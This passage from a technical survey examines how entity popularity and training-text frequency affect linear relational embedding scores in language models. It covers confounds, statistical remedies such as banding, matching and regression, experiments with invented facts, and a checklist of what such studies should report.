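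Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appears about 27,000 times in GPT-J's training text. The regression estimated 5,826 occurrences from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother. LRE scores contain some information about frequency, but they are too imprecise to replace a count for a particular entity.

### A weaker correlation in a newer model

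Rohweder and colleagues fitted LREs for 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, a newer model from the same family. Faithfulness again varied widely, from 88% for capitals to 7% for fathers and mothers, but training frequency predicted the differences less well. Across relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with object frequency and 0.14 with subject frequency.

It is tempting to conclude that the newer study overturns the older one. But the figures of 0.82 and 0.46 are not directly comparable, for several reasons:

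- *Score.* The higher figure is for causality and the lower one for faithfulness.
- *Model.* OLMo 3 is a different model from the earlier OLMo models and trained on different text.
- *Counts.* Merullo and colleagues required both names to be in the same training sequence for the OLMo models. Rohweder and colleagues required only the same document, however long, and combined the collections used in three stages of training.
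- *Correlation.* Merullo and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Rohweder and colleagues used Spearman's, which compares only the order of the relations.
- *Relations.* The newer set adds three relations about people's names, such as the religion a name suggests, and one about the continent a landmark is on. A count of documents containing both a name and a religion is a poor measure of how often the text states a fact.
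- *Filtering.* Rohweder and colleagues scored every triple in a relation, including those the model got wrong.

Chance could also explain part of the difference between the two correlations. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.46 across 28 relations, and roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.82 across 25 relations. Even if the studies had used the same measures, the difference would be only moderate evidence of a real disagreement.

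The higher correlation for object frequency is also hard to interpret. Names of sports, languages and countries are very common words, and relations with these answers also have many subjects per answer. Object frequency may predict faithfulness partly because frequent objects tend to belong to relations with a short list of familiar answers.

### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues found that their *entity lens* was a better predictor. It estimates what a model is ready to output about an entity before anyone asks a specific question. To apply it to a country, they put other countries into the prompt "{} is known for" and computed the average Jacobian. They then multiplied this matrix by the country's hidden state and used the result to rank all the tokens in the vocabulary. One version of the lens first subtracts the states of the other countries.

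They then looked up the rank of the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. The median rank was about 3 for the country a city is in, about 7 for a country's capital, about 5,000 for a person's father, and over 30,000 for a company's chief executive.

This score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness, although the lens uses no information about the relation, its wording or its possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that an LRE works when the subject's hidden state already makes the answer prominent. On this view, the capital relation has a good LRE because a country's hidden state already makes its capital prominent, and the father relation has a poor one because most people are known for things other than who their father is.

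They checked this by having the model write freely about each subject. It mentioned the country for 96% of cities and the capital for 29% of countries, but the father for only 11% of people. Across 14 relations, the lens tended to rank a relation's objects in its top five more often when the model mentioned them more often (rank correlation 0.57).

Prominence and training frequency can both be part of the explanation. A capital may be prominent in a country's hidden state because many documents about the country mention it. If so, the *share* of a subject's documents that mention the object would matter more than the absolute count. That share, pooled over each relation's triples, had a correlation of 0.55 with faithfulness, compared with 0.46 for co-occurrence. With 28 relations, the difference is too small to settle the question. Rohweder and colleagues adjusted the lens's correlation for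 the number of subjects per answer and for the general probability the model assigns to the answer token, and it stayed at about 0.75 or higher. Neither adjustment controls for how often the subject and object appear together.

The correlation also depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the scoring. In six other models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, with the lowest value for GPT-J, the model that Hernandez and colleagues mainly studied. In one Qwen model, changing the neutral prompt moved it between 0.24 and 0.73. In OLMo 3, it rose from 0.42 to 0.74 when Rohweder and colleagues corrected a scoring error in two relations about years.

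### The country test

A comparison within one relation avoids many of these difficulties. Rohweder and colleagues ran one in an experiment on capitals and largest cities. They chose countries where the two differ, so that the same answer couldn't be right for both relations. The original dataset had nine such countries, and they added 13 that are rarer in text, including Kazakhstan and Tanzania. OLMo 3 named both cities correctly for all 22.

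The LRE recovered the capital for 7 of the 9 original countries but only 5 of the 13 added ones. For some added countries, it repeated the country's name. For others, it gave a famous city connected to the country, such as Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland.

The relation, the wording and the correctness of the model's answers were the same for both groups, and every country has its own capital. The gap therefore can't come from a difference between relations or in the number of subjects that share an answer, so it is more direct evidence about popularity than a correlation across relations.

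The test is small, however. If the LRE worked equally well for both groups, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The results for largest cities were the same, 7 of 9 and 5 of 13, but they come from the same countries, so they add little independent evidence. Rohweder and colleagues don't give a training count for each country, and some of the added ones, such as Switzerland, are not obscure.

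The known-answer filter may have narrowed the gap. All nine original countries passed it, but nine of the 22 candidates for addition failed because the model gave the same city for both relations. If the LRE also performs worst on the countries that failed, including them would have widened the gap.

A relation's score can depend considerably on which subjects a probe set includes. The LRE recovered the capitals of 78% of the original nine countries, but only 55% of all 22. A researcher who tested only the original nine would probably call the relation linear, but would have more doubts after testing all 22.

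### Subjects per answer

Relations differ in the number of subjects per answer as well as in popularity, and either difference could look like a difference in linearity. When a relation has few answers, an LRE has a good chance of being right without much information about the subject. The dataset's "landmark on continent" relation has 189 landmarks per answer, and Merullo and colleagues left it out because 74% of the answers are Antarctica. Its 92% faithfulness in OLMo 3 is therefore weaker evidence of linearity than it appears.

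On its own, the number of subjects per answer had a rank correlation of 0.36 with faithfulness, which could be due to chance. It better explained the entity lens's errors. Faithfulness was 24 percentage points higher than the lens predicted for a landmark's continent and 29 points higher for the gender a name suggests, which has only two possible answers. It was 38 points lower than predicted for fathers and 26 points lower for chief executives, nearly all of whom appear as the answer only once.

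Each capital is also the answer for only one subject, so the number of subjects per answer can't explain why capitals do so much better than fathers. But the dataset has only 24 countries, all well known, and nearly a thousand people, many of them much less well known. It has no relation in which hundreds of very famous subjects each have a different and equally famous object, so it is hard to separate the effect of popularity from the effect of having many possible answers.

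A relation's structure may also matter in the other direction, when one subject has several correct objects. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) examined 40 relations between words in three models. Grammatical relations, which are one-to-one, were almost perfectly linear, while relations of meaning and general knowledge, in which a word can have several partners, were harder to approximate linearly. This is only weak evidence that structure matters, because grammatical pairs such as "walk" and "walked" also tend to share most of their spelling.

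### Answers that share a first token

Faithfulness and causality are normally measured on only the first token of an answer, which is a problem when many answers start the same way. Of the 69 universities in the dataset, 29 begin with "University", and OLMo 3 answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people. An LRE that ignored the person and always produced "University" would agree with the model 59% of the time. The fitted LRE's faithfulness for this relation was also 59%, so the score is no evidence that the LRE distinguishes one person's university from another's.

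A similar error occurred with years. OLMo 3 treats the space before a year as a separate token, so the model and the LRE both produced a space every time, and faithfulness was 100% for presidents' birth years and election years. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. LLaMA-13B splits years into single digits, and every president in the dataset was born in a year that starts with 1, so Hernandez and colleagues left both year relations out for that model.

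Shared first tokens can't explain the low scores for parents, because they should make the answers easier to match. About 60% of the mothers and fathers in the dataset share a first token with another parent, typically because they have the same first name, but faithfulness was still only 7%.

Before interpreting a faithfulness score, a researcher should calculate the score an LRE would get by always giving the model's most common first token. Reporting the number of distinct first tokens for each relation would also help, because the number of distinct objects can be much larger than the number of answers the LRE has to tell apart.

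### Obscure names that resemble better-known ones

A hidden state for an obscure subject may represent a better-known entity with a similar name. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the entity lens's top token for him was the start of "whistleblower" or a related word. Rohweder and colleagues trace this to Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens produced "machining" and "CNC", an abbreviation used for computer-controlled machine tools.

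The last few tokens of a name seem to matter most, and the first name doesn't always correct the mistake. Like the misread questions about namesakes in PopQA, this confusion could make results look worse in the tail even if the model represents the relation the same way for everyone. An LRE that correctly reads a rabbi's occupation from the hidden state for "Barry Sobel" would fail the test if the full prompt led the model to answer "actor".

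Rohweder and colleagues suspect this kind of confusion in the relations where the lens worked worst for individual facts. Within each relation, they correlated the ranks that the lens and the LRE gave the model's answer for each subject. The median correlation was only 0.24, and it was about −0.4 for a person's occupation and university. Shared first tokens probably contributed to the result for universities.

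Before fitting the LRE, a researcher can check whether the model confuses names by having it describe each subject. The researcher can then report results separately for the subjects the model identifies correctly.

### Whether an LRE is specific to its relation

Even a high score may not mean that the LRE has captured the intended relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) fitted an LRE to each relation and tested it on the subjects of every other relation. Several LREs scored above 70% on a relation they were not fitted to.

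The LREs that worked on each other's subjects usually shared a broad property. For example, the LREs for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a character trait were nearly interchangeable. LREs for a landmark's country and a country's language also transferred to some extent. Christ and colleagues conclude that LREs mostly extract broad properties such as country or gender, rather than the particular relation in the prompt.

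The rest of the experiment on countries supports the same conclusion. Rohweder and colleagues kept the offset from the LRE for capitals but replaced its matrix with the one for largest cities. The modified LRE still produced 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original. The offset alone produced none. In this case, the offset seems to determine which relation the LRE computes, while the matrix carries information about the country that works for either relation.

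A researcher who finds a good linear relational embedding (LRE) for "birthplace" should also test it on related questions, such as citizenship. If it does equally well there, it may only be capturing a general association between the person and a country. Relations with broad answers would then look more linear than relations that require a specific name, regardless of how popular their subjects are.

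### Differences between models, layers, phrasings and methods

An LRE score applies to a particular model and layer. In GPT-J, the LRE for the sport a person plays works from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then its faithfulness drops sharply. Relations rank similarly by faithfulness in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL (correlation 0.85), but less so in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B (0.58).

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, studied this variation with sentences instead of entities. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B what language a sentence was in, what tense it used, whether it was subjective and whether it was true. They then trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer from its hidden state for the sentence alone. They scored the probe's predictions against the model's answers using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against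 false alarms.

The probe scored 0.98 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma for the language of a sentence. Language and tense were already easy to read in early layers, while truth was easiest to read in the middle ones. When Valer and colleagues translated the question about language, the Italian and Spanish versions lowered Gemma's scores by about 12.5 points on average. On Llama, only the Italian version had much effect, lowering scores by about 7 points.

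Phrasing mattered less in the few factual relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked. Four versions of the question about capitals gave faithfulness scores between 84% and 87%, and three versions of the question about occupations gave 41% to 46%. These differences are small compared with the gap between the relations, but they could affect a comparison of popularity bands if the prompts for obscure subjects include extra identifying details.

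The method of approximation can also change the conclusion. Valer and colleagues' LREs matched their trained probe only on whether a sentence was true, and missed linear structure that the probe found elsewhere. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for facts about entities. They trained a linear probe for each relation on 80% of its subjects and tested it on the rest. On facts from T-REx, the probe ranked the first token of the right answer above every other token in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer.

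A poor LRE doesn't prove that the hidden state lacks a linear representation of the answer, because eight examples and an average slope may be too crude to find it. A probe trained on hundreds of examples can instead learn a pattern that the model doesn't use.

Ravfogel and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about obscure subjects. To build their main dataset, they asked Claude to list entities, giving well-known ones first and skipping any whose details were uncertain. For the T-REx test, they kept only facts for which the right answer was among the model's top three. A better method may well find linear structure for obscure subjects too, but testing this requires a probe set that includes them.

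## Separating popularity from the effect under study

Suppose a model recalls 90% of facts about common entities and 30% of facts about rare ones, and that this holds equally for two relations, A and B. In a researcher's probe set, 80% of the entities for relation A are common, but only 20% of those for relation B are. (These numbers are invented.) The average scores are:

- Relation A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
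- Relation B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The model handles both relations equally well, so the entire 36-point gap comes from the mix of entities. The same arithmetic applies to any score that varies with popularity, including the faithfulness of a linear relational embedding (LRE).

### Comparing within popularity bands

The simplest remedy is to compare the relations separately for common and rare entities. In the example, the difference between the relations is zero in both groups. A researcher who wants one number per relation can weight the two popularity bands the same way for both relations. Equal weights give 0.60 for each relation.

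This works only if the entities in a band are about equally popular in both relations, so even small sorting errors matter. Suppose page views put 10% of the truly common entities in the rare band and 10% of the truly rare ones in the common band. With 100 entities per relation, the bands look like this:

| Band by page views | Relation A | Relation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 72 common, 2 rare: 88% recalled | 18 common, 8 rare: 72% recalled |
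| Rare | 8 common, 18 rare: 48% recalled | 2 common, 72 rare: 32% recalled |

Relation A now leads by about 17 points in each band, nearly half of the original gap. This lead arises because relation B has more rare entities that can be placed in the common band by mistake, and relation A has more common entities that can be placed in the rare one. Because the lead appears in both bands, it could be mistaken for a real difference between the relations.

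Wide bands cause a similar problem. In a band from 1,000 to 100,000 monthly views, one relation's subjects may cluster near the top and the other's near the bottom. Narrower bands fix this but not the sorting errors. A better check is to repeat the comparison with a more accurate measure, such as co-occurrence counts. If the gap shrinks, popularity may well explain some of the remaining gap too.

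### Matching entities across relations

In matching, the researcher pairs each entity in one relation with an entity of similar popularity in the other and drops those without a partner. In the example, relation A has only 20 rare entities and relation B only 20 common ones, so the researcher can make 20 rare pairs and 20 common pairs. Both relations then score 60%. However, matching removes 60 of every 100 entities, and the scores apply to an even mix of rare and common entities that neither relation had originally.

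Comparing two relations with the same subjects gives the closest possible match in subject popularity. The LRE dataset allows this for fathers and mothers because, as Rohweder and colleagues point out, it lists both for 748 people. In their results for countries, faithfulness was 88% for capitals but only 40% for currencies. The subjects of both relations are well-known countries, so their popularity is a poor explanation for the gap. Co-occurrence could still explain it, since texts about a country may name its capital more often than its currency.

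Matching fails when the entities in two relations don't overlap in popularity. Suppose every country in a probe set has at least 5,000 monthly views and no athlete has more than 1,500. A program that picks the nearest partner will still produce pairs, but each country will have more than three times as many views as its athlete. Requiring the views in a pair to be within a factor of two leaves no pairs, which is the right result because these data can't separate the effect of the relation from that of popularity.

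A small overlap is not much better, because the comparison then depends on the few athletes who reach 5,000 views, and some of them may have done so only because of a brief scandal. Anyone who reports a matched comparison should therefore also report the number of pairs and the popularity of both groups after matching.

### Regression with an interaction

A regression uses all the entities, including those without a close match. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer, $f$ the entity's popularity, and $r$ a variable that is 0 for relation A and 1 for relation B. A common model is

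$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta r + \gamma \log f + \delta\, r \log f$$

If the researcher first subtracts the average of $\log f$ from every value, $\beta$ is the difference between the relations at average popularity. The slope for relation A is $\gamma$, and the interaction $\delta$ allows popularity to matter more in one relation than in the other.

The model assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer rise linearly with the logarithm of popularity. If recall stays flat among obscure entities and then climbs, the estimate of $\beta$ can be wrong. The regression also produces an estimate when the relations' popularity ranges don't overlap, by extrapolating each line beyond its data. Software rarely warns about this, so it helps to plot the two popularity distributions first.

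Whether popularity and relation interact can depend on the scale. Suppose recall falls from 95% to 80% between common and rare entities in one relation, and from 60% to 24% in another. The fall is larger in the second relation when measured in percentage points (36 instead of 15), but the odds of a correct answer fall by the same factor, 4.75, in both, so a logistic regression finds no interaction. A claim that popularity matters more for one relation should specify the scale.

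Regression can separate two correlated causes if the data include enough cases where they predict opposite outcomes. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* tests this with questions about which of two countries is larger. Countries that appear more often in the training text also tend to be larger (the correlation between the logarithms is 0.62), so a model can often be right by naming the country mentioned more often. But OLMo 2's training text mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, though Brazil's area is about 15 times France's. Pairs like this show whether the model relies on frequency or on area. Similarly, a study of relations needs both famous and obscure subjects in each relation.

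### Fitting on popular entities and testing on obscure ones

A researcher can also fit a probe or an LRE on popular entities and test it on obscure ones. If it does about as well on the obscure entities, and clearly better than always giving the most common answer, that is good evidence that the model represents the relation similarly for both groups.

A drop in performance is harder to interpret. The model may not have learned the obscure facts, it may confuse the names with better-known ones, or it may represent the relation differently. Fitting another probe on a separate set of obscure entities helps distinguish these cases. If the new probe works where the original one failed, the hidden states contain the answers, but in a different form. If both fail, the information is probably missing or in a form that neither probe can read.

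Obscure facts that the model answers correctly may be too few to fit a probe. This may matter less than expected for LREs, since Merullo and colleagues found that fitting on examples the model got wrong worked as well as fitting only on correct ones.

The popular and obscure fitting sets should also have a similar mix of answers. Rohweder and colleagues tested a version of their entity lens that subtracts the hidden states of eight reference people. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the reference people all spoke other languages and 665 when they all spoke French. A popular set of mostly Americans could therefore give different results from an obscure set of Brazilians even if popularity had no effect.

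### Whether to adjust for popularity at all

Whether to adjust for popularity depends on the question. A relation affects which entities enter the probe set, their popularity affects how much training text covers them, and the amount of text affects the model. A researcher who claims that capitals are inherently easier to represent than fathers should adjust for popularity, because this path can also produce a difference between the two.

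If the question is why a representation forms, training frequency is a possible cause, so adjusting for it would remove the effect under study. Merullo and colleagues asked this kind of question when they related LRE quality to co-occurrence.

Co-occurrence can be part of a relation's own effect. Writers probably mention a country's capital more readily than a politician's father, because of what the two relations are. If a researcher adjusts only for the subject's popularity, the difference between relations still includes any difference in how often people write about the facts. Adjusting for co-occurrence as well shows whether a difference remains when subject and object appear together equally often. Both comparisons can be useful, but they can give different answers.

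It is tempting to adjust for accuracy too, or to keep only the facts that the model gets right. But frequency affects accuracy, so this can remove part of the effect and also create a new bias. Here is an invented example with 100 common and 100 rare facts:

- The model can guess half of the facts in each group from the name, and always gets those right.
- It gets the other half right 80% of the time for common facts and 20% for rare ones.
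- An LRE works for 90% of the guessable facts and 50% of the others, regardless of popularity.

Before filtering, the LRE works for 70% of the facts in each group. The known-answer filter keeps 50 guessable and 40 other facts from the common group, and the LRE works for 72% of them. It keeps 50 guessable facts and only 10 others from the rare group, and the LRE works for 83% of those. The filter makes the LRE look 11 points better on rare facts than on common ones, because most of the rare facts that pass are guessable.

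Adding accuracy to a regression can distort the result in the same way. In Merullo and colleagues' data, LRE causality correlated at 0.74 with accuracy and 0.82 with co-occurrence, so adjusting for accuracy could hide much of the link with co-occurrence even if co-occurrence is the cause. Reporting results with and without the filter is safer.

### Correlations across relations and across facts

A correlation across some 25 relations, like the 0.82 between co-occurrence and causality, describes averages. It doesn't establish that facts with more co-occurrences have better representations than other facts in the same relation. In this invented example, the two levels show opposite trends:

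| Relation | Average count | Average score | Score of its rarer facts | Score of its commoner facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 100 | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Y | 1,000 | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| Z | 10,000 | 80% | 85% | 75% |

Across relations, the average score has a perfect positive correlation with the logarithm of the average count, but within each relation, rarer facts score higher. This could happen if relations with high counts also had fewer possible answers, and that caused their high scores.

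Real scores can also correlate differently across relations than within them. The entity lens predicted LRE scores well across the relations Rohweder and colleagues studied, but much less well within individual relations, where the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.66.

A weak correlation within relations doesn't prove that frequency has no effect. Merullo and colleagues note that subjects and objects in the same relation tend to have similar frequencies, which leaves little variation to measure. Scores for single facts are also noisy, and averaging over a relation removes much of that noise. So the correlation across relations can be higher even when the underlying effect is the same size at both levels.

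The researcher can estimate both effects in one regression. For fact $i$ in relation $j$, let $x_{ij}$ be the logarithm of the co-occurrence count and $\bar{x}_j$ its average in that relation:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha + \gamma_W (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j) + \gamma_B\, \bar{x}_j + u_j$$

The slope $\gamma_W$ describes facts within a relation, the slope $\gamma_B$ describes the relations' averages, and $u_j$ allows for other differences between relations. The estimate of $\gamma_B$ is based on only 25 relations, however many facts the dataset contains.

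### Training on invented facts

Experiments that change the training text avoid many of these problems. The deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues did this with real facts, but a model may have learned a real fact from other wordings or inferred it from related facts. Researchers who use invented facts can control how often each one appears in the training text.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had GPT-4 write passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars. They resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted each passage either once or ten times, with 100 training steps between repeats. The repeats were either identical or reworded. The researchers used 1,800 test items to track the probability the models assigned to the invented facts.

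The probability jumped after each exposure and then declined. Chang and colleagues measured retention $R$, the share of the total gain that remains, and found that it fell roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of steps since its peak:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Starting from a checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model forgot sentences taken from the passages faster after identical repeats ($a$ = 0.25) than after reworded ones ($a$ = 0.21). A larger $a$ means faster forgetting.

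If retention reaches zero before the fact appears again, the gains never accumulate. Chang and colleagues therefore propose a *learnability threshold*, a maximum interval between mentions beyond which a model can't learn a fact however long it trains. On this account, the spacing of mentions matters as well as their total number. The threshold also depends on training settings such as batch size (the number of text sequences per training step). Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 made the estimated threshold dozens of times shorter.

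The threshold is an extrapolation from the forgetting curves, and Chang and colleagues warn that it probably varies between real facts, for example with the number of similar facts in the text. The model that Gottesman and colleagues trained learned some facts from very few shared mentions, which is another reason not to treat the threshold as a sharp cutoff.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, controlled the frequency of every entity. They trained a model with 44 million parameters entirely on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. The $i$-th most common person appeared with a probability proportional to

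$$\frac{1}{i^{\alpha}}$$

so everyone is equally common when $\alpha = 0$, and larger values give more of the text to a few people. Among 10,000 people, an exponent of 0.7 makes the most common person appear about 630 times as often as the rarest.

The model first learned how common each answer was overall, then stopped improving for a while before it learned facts about individuals. This plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8. Zucchet and colleagues argue that people who appear often help the model develop the attention patterns it needs for recall, which it can then use for everyone else. After the plateau, an even distribution is better, because the rarest people in an uneven one lower the average. How well a model learns about an obscure person can therefore depend on how often the text mentions other people as well as that person.

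A count of mentions is also an incomplete measure of exposure. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained an existing 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 2.9% of the questions about the first 19 when training had repeated the same statements, and 36.8% when it had used varied examples.

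These experiments also need controls and repeat runs. *Hubble* (2025) trains models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, with and without inserted texts, on 100 and 500 billion tokens. The models without the insertions show how many answers come from guessing. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from identical stretches of training, so they ran each condition of their ParaRel experiment five times.

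Invented names may not be entirely new to a model either. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) counted how often real and invented names occur in the training text of the Pythia models. Depending on the relation, the median count was 112 to 1,989 for real names and 0 to 2 for invented ones. Where the median was 2, at least half of the invented names occurred twice or more.

Studies with invented facts can show that frequency affects learning, but not how much of the gap between two real relations it explains. Real facts are often connected. An Italian name makes an Italian birthplace more likely, and a person's job is related to their employer. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) assigns each of 10,000 invented people a name, birthplace, job and employer independently and at random. This prevents a model from guessing the other facts from the name, but it also removes the related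 facts that may help a model learn about a real obscure person.

A useful compromise is to change how often real entities appear in the training text. The study of country comparisons trained models with 163 million parameters on text in which all countries appeared about equally often. This greatly weakened the models' early tendency to choose the more frequently mentioned country. The result is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause this tendency, at least in small models.

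### Estimating effects without retraining

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated an effect of co-occurrence from existing text and models. They wanted to know whether a model tends to name the object that appears most often with the subject, even when the prompt asks about something else. Their method works like this:

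1. For each subject and object, count the sentences in Wikipedia and a collection of books that mention both.
2. Take the subject's most frequent object and its next most frequent one. For the browser Safari, these are Apple (269 sentences) and Google (256).
3. Use prompts that express the relation, such as "Safari is a product of", and others that don't, such as "Safari was sold to".
4. Compare how often the model predicts each of the two objects within five bands of co-occurrence, and average the differences with the same weights.

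In symbols, step 4 uses

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

where $x$ is whether the object is the subject's most frequent one, $y$ is whether the model predicts it, $c$ is the co-occurrence band, and $do(x)$ means setting $x$ by intervention instead of merely observing it. This is the comparison within bands from the start of this section, written as a causal estimate.

The estimated effect was 18.5 percentage points for the smaller BERT and 19.8 for the larger one. It was 5.8 points for a version of RoBERTa that the researchers trained on the same text, so the effect depends on the model as well as the text. A hypothetical model that always gives the right answer would score 0.23, and models with random weights scored close to zero, which suggests that the method doesn't create the effect by itself.

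The effect also varied greatly between relations. Averaged over 25 versions of BERT, it was 0.01 points for occupation, 1.9 for place of birth, 57.6 for "capital of" and 57.7 for manufacturer. A regression that assumes the same effect of co-occurrence in every relation could therefore be badly wrong.

All these estimates assume that the researchers have measured everything that affects both co-occurrence and the prediction. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. Their highest band also includes every pair with more than 1,000 shared sentences, so it covers both Paris and France, which share 31,535, and Paris and Germany, which share 3,042. Part of the estimated effect may therefore come from the size of the counts rather than from the object being the most frequent one.

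### What to report

A reader can judge how far popularity might explain a result if the study states:

- the population of entities, the date of the knowledge base, and how many triples each selection rule removed in each popularity band;
- the measure of popularity or training frequency, the period it covers, and how the researchers handled shared names and zero counts;
- the median and spread of subject popularity, object popularity and co-occurrence for each relation;
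- the range of popularity that the relations share, and the number of entities inside it;
- the score and sample size for each relation in each band, and the weights behind any average;
- the score from always giving the relation's most common answer, also by band;
- the number of facts in each band before and after any known-answer filter, and the results without the filter where possible;
- every variable that the analysis adjusts for, and why it is a nuisance and not part of the effect;
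- whether each correlation is across relations or across facts, and how many of them it covers;
- the popularity value and the model's answer for every triple, so that others can redraw the bands.
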